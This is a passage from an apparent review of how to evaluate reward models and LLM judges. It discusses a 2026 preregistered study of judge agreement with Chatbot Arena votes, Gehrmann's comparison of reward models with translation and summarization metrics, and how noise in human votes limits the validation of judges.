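All the judges in the studies above date from 2025 or earlier. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested five newer language models as prompted judges. They preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results. The judges compared responses in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests between nine systems, seeing each pair in both orders. If a judge's verdict changed with the order, Han and Kim counted a tie.

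The table gives Cohen's κ, which measures agreement with individual votes beyond chance, and τ for the ranking.

| Judge | κ | τ | System pairs in the wrong order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Majority vote of the five | 0.27 | 0.778 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.667 | 6 |
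| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.167 | 15 |

Han and Kim predicted low agreement on single votes but a median τ above 0.8. The median was 0.667. A majority vote of the five judges did not beat the best single judges, as one would expect if several judges share a bias or one is much worse than the rest.

More verdicts did not make the weaker judges reliable. Voters had a fairly clear favorite in 23 system pairs, and Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably found it in 22 of them with only 25 verdicts. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, Luna still could not reliably find the favorite in 16 of the 23 pairs, Opus in eight and Sonnet in six. A ranking of nine systems is so coarse that random errors could have produced every judge's τ, but the direction of the errors was not random. Opus and Sonnet favored Anthropic's systems more than voters did, and both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh.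 OpenAI's Luna favored Anthropic's systems even more.

Two judges from different companies could agree and still be wrong, as Haiku and Flash-Lite were on one pair. Requiring a second judge to agree removed most of Luna's mistakes, but it left a conclusion for only eight of the 23 pairs.

Han and Kim dropped a sixth judge and changed the majority-vote rule after seeing the Anthropic models' results, and they disclose both changes. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, so its poor result may not reflect what it can do. None of the judges was a scalar reward model, so the study shows how much rankings can vary between capable judges, but not how much they would vary between reward models.

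### Testing reward models as evaluation metrics

Researchers in translation and summarization have checked automatic metrics against human ratings for many years. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models do the same job as these metrics, and that reward-model researchers should learn from the earlier work. He found that under 10% of citations cross between the two fields. He thinks this separation leads reward-model researchers to repeat known mistakes, such as rewarding features that merely correlate with quality.

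One of Gehrmann's experiments used a benchmark that tests whether reward models can pick which of two translations people rated higher. The benchmark's paper had concluded that difficult pairs called for more sophisticated methods, but it had not tested an existing translation metric. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter metric from 2022.

| Translation | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
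|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |

The small metric was clearly better on translations into Chinese and clearly worse on translations into English. It would have been a useful baseline, but these results do not show that metrics are better overall. In a second experiment, language models judged whether an article supported its summary. Their answers correlated with human judgments at 0.50 at most, compared with 0.59 for a metric trained on that task. Both experiments used prompted language models, so neither result is direct evidence about scalar reward models.

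A metric usually measures one defined quality, such as whether a summary is supported by its source, and researchers can check it against people's ratings of that quality. A general reward model combines accuracy, tone, safety and its developer's rules into one number. Gehrmann questions whether a general benchmark can fairly compare such models, since each organization may want something different. If reward models are checked the way metrics are, anyone claiming that a policy is more honest should first show that the judge's scores track human ratings of honesty.

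### The limits of human votes

Human votes have random errors and biases. Suppose that 75% of the time, a voter picks the response most people would prefer. A perfect judge would agree with 75% of votes, and a judge that is right 85% of the time would agree with 67.5% (0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25). That is close to the best results on Frick and colleagues' benchmark, so an accuracy between 60% and 70% may be due as much to noisy votes as to a poor judge. Han and Kim cite an analysis of 2026 votes in which twelve language models all chose the same response, but the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Single votes aren't enough to tell whether the voters or the models were wrong.

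Random disagreement among voters averages out in a ranking, as a judge's random errors do, but tastes that most voters share still affect the result. The longer response won about 60% of the votes in Frick and colleagues' data, and the votes don't show how often it deserved to win. In Han and Kim's study, the two larger Anthropic models agreed with voters less than the small Haiku model did. The larger models may have been worse judges, or they may have given correctness more weight than casual voters do.

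Human votes are also useful for checking a judge only on the kinds of conversation people voted on. Frick and colleagues removed potentially harmful conversations from their data, so a high τ on their benchmark is no evidence that a reward model can rank policies by harmlessness, which was half of Pant's evaluation.

The most useful votes are on responses from the policies being compared. If a judge and a human voter disagree on 35% of pairs, 200 votes are enough to estimate the judge's bias toward one of two policies to within about 8 percentage points, and about 840 votes are enough to estimate it to within 4. A researcher could also use these votes to correct the judge's win rate. Han and Kim cite a proof that such a correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed when the judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates. A large judge is probably much more accurate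 than half-billion-parameter policies, so the correction could save more labels.
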